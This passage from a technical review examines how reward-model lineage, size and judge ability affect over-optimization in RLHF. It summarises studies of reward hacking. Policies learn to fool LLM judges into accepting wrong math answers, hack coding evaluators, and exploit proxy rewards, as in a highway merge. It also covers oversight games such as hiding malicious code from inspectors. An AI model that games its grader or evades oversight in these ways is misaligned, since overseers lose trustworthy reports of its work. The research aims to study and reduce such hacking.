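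Training $\pi_1$ on this reward with a KL penalty would ideally produce $\pi_2$. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect training. Very rare words can have huge probability ratios, so the researchers weighted each word's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models. For a question about "the greatest thing ever", with Gemma 2 2B as $\pi_1$ and Llama 3.2 3B as $\pi_2$, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3 model, from 1B to 70B parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

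Even a lot of preference data doesn't reliably remove the difference. Other researchers had trained a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still showed a large gap, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities. Reward models built on Qwen favored relationship words even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between the Qwen models and either the Llama or Gemma models.

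Developers who train a Llama policy with a Gemma or Qwen reward model may unintentionally give the policy that family's values. A reward model trained from the same starting model as the policy shares the policy's leanings, so it is unlikely to correct them. The size of either effect is unknown, because Christian and colleagues measured scores for single words and didn't train policies on those scores.

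### Rebuilding or adapting the reward model

The simplest remedy is to copy a good reward model's data and settings but start from the policy's own checkpoint. For the recipe with both datasets, switching the starting model from Llama Instruct to Tülu 3 8B SFT lowered the RewardBench 2 score from about 72 to 67.9 but raised the PPO result from about 55 to 60.4. This approach requires the preference data, which some reward model creators don't release, and the data should include the policy's own responses. The new reward model also scores lower at best-of-16 selection (53.8, against about 56), so a team that uses reward models for both PPO and best-of-N selection may want to keep a separate one for each.

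R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, adapts an existing reward model during training and gives it the policy's *hidden states*, the internal vectors that the policy calculates for each token. In one example, a reward model had learned to overrate apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. Hidden states might help detect such behavior. On prompts where the researchers had sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, hidden states had an average similarity of 0.75 between two normal responses, 0.67 between two exploitative ones, and 0.45 between one of each.

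An ordinary reward model computes a score from one vector that summarizes the whole response. R2M adds an attention layer that compares this vector with all the policy's hidden states and collects the relevant information into a second vector. It computes the score from a weighted average of the two vectors. The original vector starts with all the weight and keeps at least 60% or 70% of it, depending on the policy. The policy and the reward model can have different tokenizers because the layer accepts any number of hidden states and doesn't have to match them to the reward model's tokens.

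After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention layer and the scoring layer. It treats the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses as a new preference pair and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term is meant to spread out the scores within a group, but it standardizes them first, so multiplying every gap by ten wouldn't change this term. It instead encourages one response to stand out from the rest. Only the Bradley-Terry term directly widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

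The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with the same Llama-based reward model throughout.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| GRPO, frozen reward model | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| GRPO, scoring layer updated | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| GRPO, R2M without updates | 17.4 | 25.6 |
| GRPO, R2M | 25.8 | 35.6 |

Updating the scoring layer alone gave only part of the gain, so the hidden states seem to contribute. They help only after the new layer has been trained to use them. In a separate test with the Llama policy, R2M without updates did about as badly as R2M with random noise in place of the hidden states. With updates, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% for the Qwen run and 78.6% for the Llama run.

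R2M improved the Llama policy by 6.1 points over ordinary GRPO and the Qwen policy by 3.1. If R2M mainly helped by bridging the gap between unrelated models, the Qwen policy should have gained more, but the policies also differ in size and initial ability, so the comparison doesn't rule out such a benefit. Huang and colleagues also prove that R2M has a lower upper bound on its error than an ordinary reward model, but its actual error may not be lower.

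R2M may also introduce new weaknesses. Its new preference pairs come from its own scores, so if it ranks an exploitative response first, the update trains it to prefer that response even more. Because the score depends on the policy's hidden states as well as the text, a policy could in principle drift toward hidden states that score well without writing anything better. In these experiments, R2M's policies moved further from their starting point than ordinary ones and still won more comparisons. However, each run used only about 51,000 responses, and over-optimization can take longer to appear.

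## How the size of a trained reward model affects over-optimization

Size is easier to study by itself than tokenizer or lineage, because developers release models of several sizes with the same tokenizer and similar training. In most experiments, larger reward models produce better policies, even when the reward model is already larger than the policy. Results are mixed on whether a larger policy exploits the same reward model more than a smaller one does.

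### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization against reward models of many sizes. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a 1.2B policy against each one with PPO or best-of-*n*. Every model was a version of GPT-3, so the model family stayed the same while the reward model's size ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5 times the policy's.

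The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gain in gold reward then followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The two methods have different coefficients.

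To find the peak for best-of-*n*, set the slope of the first formula to zero:

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at $d=5$ with a gain of 5. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 moves the peak to $d=10$ and doubles the gain to 10. With $\beta=0.2$, the gain has already fallen back to zero at $d=10$.

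These numbers only illustrate the formula. Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching $d=5$ would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction at $n=60{,}000$, where $d$ is about 3.2.

For reinforcement learning, the same steps give

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta\,d^*$$

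The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold right at the start of training, but it fit the rest of the curve better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

With both methods, $\beta$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In best-of-*n*, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from its smaller $\beta$. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small changes matter. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

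Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected gold reward rises by only a fraction of each point gained on the proxy:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance would make this fraction 0.8. The policy would improve more slowly than its scores, but it would never get worse. The fall after the peak needs another cause, and the researchers attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer it saw in training. On this reading, the smaller $\beta$ of larger reward models means that they remain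 reliable further from their training data.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and answers to a single prompt don't follow the curve neatly. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score was higher, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

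A KL penalty didn't make up for a weak reward model. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should help more. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up to $d$, using a new reward model for each of $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. Small reward models have a larger $\beta$, so they would benefit most.

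Larger reward models helped only when there was enough data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones didn't need much less data to pass this threshold. Other experiments inside OpenAI contradicted this last finding. The researchers also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would resist over-optimization equally well, whatever their size, but found only weak evidence for it.

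The setup may make large reward models look better than they are, because the gold reward came from a 6B GPT-3 model and the larger proxies were closer to it in size. They may have been better at copying its quirks as well as its accurate scores, and copying the quirks wouldn't help them match human ratings.

### Larger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues also compared 1.2B and 6B policies, using the same 12-million-parameter reward model for both. The 6B policy started better and gained less. But both policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. A 3B reward model gave similar results. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize faster, and they call the finding counterintuitive.

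Replacing the 1.2B policy with the 6B one cut the ratio of reward model size to policy size to a fifth but hardly moved the peak, whereas changing the reward model's size moved it clearly. This is evidence against the size ratio as the main cause of over-optimization. But two policy sizes can't establish a trend, and according to the paper, its scaling laws may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

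Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the more worrying result that, outside language, larger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. They trained agents on four tasks (controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game) with nine hand-written proxy rewards, each slightly different from the true reward, and varied the agents' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. As the agents got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size.

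In the clearest case, a highway merge, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents slowed the traffic a little to let cars merge. Above a certain size, agents stopped the merging cars, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the merging cars stuck. Researchers could not have predicted this change by plotting the smaller agents' results.

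In most of these tasks, the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, so a high correlation didn't rule out exploitation. However, making the agent larger wasn't always harmful. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents also scored more points because they flew better.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, while Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved the same distance. Pan's agents also learned from scratch, so a small one may have been unable to carry out the exploit. A pretrained language model of either size can already write long, confident or repetitive answers, so a sudden jump would be less likely, at least with exploits this simple.

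Results from newer experiments with language models also conflict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B learned medical tasks from the same weak grader, which checked their answers against a list of criteria. The larger policies did better according to a panel of reference graders, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three, much as Gao's result would suggest.

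*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking on coding tasks increased with policy size, from a rate of 0.48 at 7B to 0.65 at 14B. Hacking became visible only in models that also showed, when probed, some grasp of how the evaluator worked, which resembles Pan's thresholds. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies hacked less, but the rate for a 32B policy was still 11.9% in the most favorable setting, with a better-designed reward and clean data.

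A larger policy is better both at the task and at finding exploits. Whether the exploit is harder than the task probably determines which ability matters more. Writing a longer answer takes no skill, so a larger policy has little advantage in exploiting a grader that rewards length. Its extra ability helps more when the exploit takes skill, such as working out which tests an evaluator will run.

### Judges larger than the policy

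Gao's largest reward model was 2.5 times the size of the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) went slightly beyond this ratio and used modern judges that compare two responses in text. For their gold model, they fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on the gold model's verdicts for about 21,800 other pairs.

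Each size came in two versions, an answer-only judge trained with supervised fine-tuning to name the better story directly and a reasoning judge trained with GRPO to write out its reasoning first. The judges' verdicts were then used to train Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B through online DPO. Each judge compared every pair of stories in both orders, and the software discarded the pair if the verdicts canceled out.

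The gold model compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons. The table shows the average of each run's five highest ratings.

| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1 | 1467 | 1326 |
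| 4B | 8B | 2 | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 3.5 | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 0.5 | 1645 | 1402 |

The 4B policy kept improving with larger answer-only judges, even ones larger than itself. The 8B reasoning judge also helped more than the 4B one, but the 14B reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8B.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a regression to all 16 combinations, using the logarithms of judge and policy size. For answer-only judges, each doubling of judge size was associated with 136 more Elo points, and each doubling of policy size with 176. For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119. Ratings rose with both sizes, whereas a larger policy with the same judge should have done worse if the size ratio were what mattered.

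The figure of 136 overstates what a developer gains by going beyond the policy's size. From the 4B to the 14B answer-only judge, the rating rose by 163 points over 1.8 doublings, or about 90 points per doubling, so the gain per doubling must have been larger among judges smaller than the policy. The regression also uses only eight combinations for each kind of judge, with one run of each. The researchers changed one size at a time and kept the other at 4B, so the results don't show whether an 8B policy would gain more from a 14B judge than a 4B policy does.

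For answer-only judges, these ratings also provide little evidence about over-optimization. The runs lasted about 460 steps, and the best ones peaked between steps 420 and 460. The ratings therefore show how far a policy got in that time, but not when its gold reward would have started to fall.

The reasoning judges did produce a clear decline. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy had the highest peak but lost its lead early. In a separate comparison, the 4B policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

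Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a larger policy may have moved further in each step, so the early peak may not show that larger policies exploit a judge sooner, which would contradict Gao's finding. They couldn't fully reconstruct how their KL records had been smoothed and otherwise processed, so they don't use them to compare policies at equal distances. The early peak still matters in practice, because developers who stop every run at the same step would have missed the 8B policy's best version by more than 300 steps.

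When judging Reddit stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges of the same size, yet the answer-only judges produced higher-rated policies in seven of the eight size combinations. Higher accuracy didn't always mean a better policy even within a single training run. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. These results count against the idea that validation accuracy alone determines how well a reward model resists over-optimization. They don't show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned. Fine-tuning itself helped a great deal. The policy peaked at 961 points with the fine-tuned 4B answer-only judge, compared with only 476 with an untrained one.

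The most serious limitation is the gold model. It belongs to the same family as every judge and policy, it produced the judges' labels, and it is an answer-only model, so it may favor policies trained by answer-only judges. When a different, much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from both kinds of training, those from answer-only training won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In the run that paired a 4B policy with a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Readers would probably not rate such a collection highly, so the gold model may have missed some reward hacking. The study also covers only creative writing, where no program can check the answers.

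### Reasoning tasks and general chat

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested the effect of reward-model size on tasks with known answers. They trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same mixture of chat, math and code data and used each to train a 9B policy based on Zhipu AI's GLM4. The scores below are averages over five tests of math, science, code and general knowledge. The policy scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

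| Training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 responses per prompt | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 responses per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses per prompt | 53.1 | 53.9 |

Policies trained with the 32B reward model scored higher every time than those trained with the 9B one, but by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. The 32B model's advantage was larger when it selected among finished responses, which means that much of that advantage was lost in training the policy. Sampling more responses also closed part of the gap. With PPO, going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt added 0.7 points with the 9B reward model and only 0.1 with the 32B one.

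On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference data, but they didn't test this, for instance by adding noise to the labels on purpose. The explanation is plausible, because a math answer is either right or wrong, while labelers often disagree about which chat response is better. A larger model can memorize more of those disagreements. In Gao's main experiments, the gold model's labels contained no noise, so this kind of overfitting couldn't have appeared there.

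Larger policies gained less, as they had in Gao's experiments. With the 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. The reward model had less than a sixth of the larger policy's parameters, which may explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because the gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters. The larger policies also started with better scores, which left them less room to improve.

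### A weak reward model with a strong policy

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study this pairing mathematically in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so the only limit is what each model can represent. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best possible policy under a KL penalty. The reward model is *weak* if no setting of its weights reproduces $r^*$, and the policy is *strong* if some setting of its weights reproduces $\pi^*$.

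Suppose that labelers prefer correct proofs, but the reward model is too small to check a proof and learns only that longer proofs are usually correct. A policy trained with reinforcement learning against it will write longer proofs, even if the policy could have learned to write correct ones. The comparisons contained the right lesson, but the reward model lost it. Ordinary DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly, so a strong policy can still learn the right lesson. Shi and colleagues prove that, in this case,

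$$V(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le V(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=V(\pi^*)$$

where $V$ is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and that the inequality is strict in some environments. If the policy is weak and the reward model is strong, the order reverses, and training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO.

DPO's advantage depends on where its comparisons come from. In Raychev's experiments, the policies also learned through a form of DPO, but a small judge chose the winner of each comparison, so the judge's limits still affected the policies.

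A small reward model isn't necessarily weak in this sense, because its job is simpler than the policy's. It only has to score finished responses. The policy has to choose each token according to what is likely to follow, which requires it to represent

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_0}\Big[e^{q^*(y_{t+1})/\beta}\Big]$$

at every token except the last, where $q^*$ equals the reward itself. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose that a token has two possible endings, each with a probability of 0.5 under the starting policy, and that their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the value of the token is

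$$0.5\,\log\big(0.5\,e^{2}+0.5\,e^{0}\big)\approx 0.72$$

The reward model needs only the 1 and the 0, but the policy needs the 0.72, which depends on both the rewards and the starting policy's probabilities. In a long response, such values build on one another at every token. Shi and colleagues suggest this is one reason developers can often get acceptable results with a small reward model, as OpenAI did for the largest InstructGPT policy.

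A simple reward also takes less data to learn. If only a few features of a response affect its reward, a reward model can focus on those features, while the values that DPO has to learn also depend on everything the starting policy might write next. The researchers prove that DPO needs more data than a reward model in a simplified task with two-token responses. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model's advantage over DPO was larger with fewer comparisons.

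They checked the main predictions with a 774M GPT-2 model. To make a weak reward model, they trained only its last block and scoring layer and froze the rest. Reinforcement learning with this reward model did worse than online DPO, which used true preferences. With a perfect reward model and a policy whose first half was frozen, reinforcement learning did better. The experiment agrees with the theory, but freezing layers isn't the same as using a smaller model, which also has less knowledge from pretraining. The theory compares the policies at the end of training, so it doesn't predict when the gold reward will peak.

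### How much the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add something that Gao's formulas leave out, the amount of preference data. They treat each response as having a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average gold reward by more than

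$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula follows from the fact that the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A KL divergence of $K$ lets a policy choose among roughly $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they carry no information about any others. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ therefore limits the gain. Since $K=d^2$, the limit set by $e^K$ grows in proportion to $d$, just as Gao's curve for best-of-*n* does at first. The limit set by $2M$ stays the same however much the policy is optimized.

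With $p=1$, the gain reaches its maximum at a KL divergence of about 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

The researchers tested the predicted effect of data on Qwen3 reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, using a 70B reward model from the Llama family as the gold reward. They trained the Qwen3 models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. When the labels had no noise, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation at each size. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain logarithm fit the 0.6B results almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%) and fit them slightly better when the labels were noisy.

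This refines Gao's curve but doesn't replace it. The limit applies to the best possible use of the data, so it levels off instead of falling. Optimizing against a real reward model can still lower the gold reward once it goes past the point the data supports. The formula also has no term for the reward model's size. Aouad and colleagues show that data has a similar effect at all three sizes, but their fits don't compare peak heights across sizes.

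A larger reward model might therefore get closer to the ceiling without raising it. If so, enlarging the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons should bring diminishing gains. That would fit the modest benefit of Hou's 32B reward model, but the study included no policy training, so it can't confirm this.

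## Whether a judge's ability or its gap to the policy decides how it is fooled

A judge that is larger than the policy is usually also more accurate, so when it resists reward hacking better, the reason could be either the *gap* between them (how far the judge is ahead of the policy or behind it) or the judge's own *ability* to tell right answers from wrong ones. If resistance depends on the gap, a judge that works today will stop working as the policy improves, and every stronger policy will need a stronger judge. A good judge can stay in use for longer if resistance depends on its ability.

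*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) states that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Most experiments can't distinguish this claim from the alternative that the judge's own ability decides how it is fooled. If a developer keeps the policy and replaces a 3B judge with a 7B one, the judge's ability rises both in absolute terms and relative to the policy. Most size sweeps of trained reward models have this confound. Keeping the judge and changing the policy changes the gap while holding the judge's ability fixed, but different policies also make different kinds of mistakes.

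A better test trains each of several policies against each of several judges, then compares pairs that have similar gaps in ability but different judges. If the gap determines how a judge is fooled, training should go much the same way in both pairs. If the judge's own ability matters more, the more accurate judge should take longer to fool.

### A model based on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the gap account into a mathematical model. An overseer plays a game against a second model that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating for that game, $E_J$ for the overseer and $E_M$ for the other model, and the overseer wins with probability

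$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_M-E_J)/400}}$$

A model's rating in the game depends on its general ability $g$, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Below some level of ability, a model can't play at all and its rating is flat. Above a second level, it plays as well as the game allows and its rating is flat again. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

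$$E_J=a_J+m_J\,g_J,\qquad E_M=a_M+m_M\,g_M$$

The slopes $m_J$ and $m_M$ measure how much general ability helps each side. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

$$E_J-E_M=(a_J-a_M)+m_J\,g_J-m_M\,g_M$$

Both accounts are special cases of this. If the slopes are equal, only the difference $g_J-g_M$ matters, which is the gap account. If $m_M$ is zero, only the judge's ability matters. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and the two sides are evenly matched. If the overseen model then gains 400 points of general ability, the judge's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. With $m_M=0$, it stays at 50%.

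The slopes differed widely among the four games that Engels and colleagues tested. In a debate game, where a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat as theirs rose, which fits the ability account. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, more capable attackers did much better, though mainly because more of their code worked, and more capable inspectors hardly improved. In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit, ability helped both sides.

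The researchers also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia and about 10% for the other two games. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time.

None of these models learned from the overseer's verdicts. The researchers only prompted them to play, and they name reinforcement learning as a future test. The mathematical model is therefore useful mainly for asking precisely how large each slope is when a policy trains against a judge.

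Without training, a judge's ability and its gap to the policy both seem to affect how easily it is fooled. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible errors, while a strong model's early mistake often carries through an otherwise coherent solution. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a correlation above 0.9, but on hard math problems, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65% however capable the judge was.

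### Two policies and eight judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the crossed experiment with training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Each policy was then trained using GRPO with no KL penalty against a judge given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Four judges graded both policies and four more graded only one, which made 12 pairs and 42 runs.

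The judges differed in how many wrong answers they accepted at the start, so Wang measured what training added. For each pair, the threshold for accepting an answer was set so that the judge initially accepted 80% of the correct ones. If $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate at that point and FPR the rate later in training, the *fooled fraction* is

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

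$h$ is 0 if the judge rejects wrong answers as often as it did at first, and 1 if it accepts them all. Against the 1.5B policy, the 7B Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.218 to 0.54, so $h=0.322/0.782\approx0.41$, meaning the judge had lost about two fifths of its initial ability to reject wrong answers.

The table is sorted by the judge's AUC on the starting policy's answers. The gap is the log-odds of that AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The last two columns give the average step at which $h$ reached 0.3 and the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

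| Judge | Policy | AUC | Gap | Steps to $h=0.3$ | Final $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.8 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 |
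| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 |

More accurate judges ended up less fooled. The rank correlation between AUC and final $h$ was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's gap to the policy and final $h$ was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

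Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance. In the first, the gap was larger between the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge (2.4) than between the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge (1.5), so the gap account predicts that the 3B judge should last at least as long. Instead, the 3B judge reached $h=0.5$ after 26 steps and the 7B judge after 90, about 3.5 times as many. The second comparison came out the same way. The 3.5 ratio is a little fragile, because 0.5 lies just above the level at which the 7B judge settled, and one of that judge's four runs never reached it. At $h=0.3$ the ratio was 2.6, still a clear difference.

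Comparing different policies with the same judge also tests the gap account. The larger policy is closer to the judge in ability, so it should fool the judge sooner if the gap is what matters. With three of the four shared judges, the larger policy took longer to reach $h=0.3$, and with the 7B judge the difference was within the noise. In one result that favors the gap account, the 1.5B policy brought the 7B judge to $h=0.5$ in about 90 steps, while the 0.5B policy needed about 190. But the $h=0.5$ threshold is fragile, and after Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread, both policies ended up fooling the judge equally.

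The gap may still matter before training. All four shared judges began with a higher false-positive rate on the 1.5B policy's wrong answers than on the 0.5B policy's. The 1.5B Qwen judge's rates, for example, were 0.56 and 0.45. This agrees with the finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. The fooled fraction subtracts this initial difference, so it can't show any effect the gap has before training.

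### What the policies learned

The policies learned to convince their judges but got little or no better at solving problems. Under all eight judges, accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points on average, while the judges accepted more and more answers. The most extreme case was the 1B OLMo judge, which by step 150 accepted every answer the 0.5B policy gave to held-out problems, although the policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2%.

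Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach the policy anything. To check this, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their grading. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so the recipe may explain that policy's lack of progress. Because accuracy didn't clearly improve at first, these runs show how fast and how far a policy exploits mistakes that the judge made from the beginning, rather than the rise and fall of the gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

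The answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions, unlike the near-empty responses that some judges accept. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Of 220 answers that fooled the judges, 127 had the wrong setup, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 contained a misread quantity.

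### What 12 pairs can't settle

The correlation with AUC is stronger than the correlation with the gap, but the difference is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, which doesn't rule out the gap as the explanation. For speed, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent even though many share a judge or a policy.

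The study's design makes it hard to tell whether a judge's ability or its gap to the policy decides how it is fooled. For a single policy, the gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between policies can separate the two explanations, and the study had just two policies, both small. Adding a third and fourth policy would help more than adding judges.

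The measure of ability also depends partly on the policy. Wang calculated AUC on each policy's own answers, and the 3B Llama judge scored 0.762 on one policy and 0.697 on the other. The gap compares the judge's skill at judging with the policy's skill at solving, because Wang recorded how well the judges solved the problems for only two of the judges.

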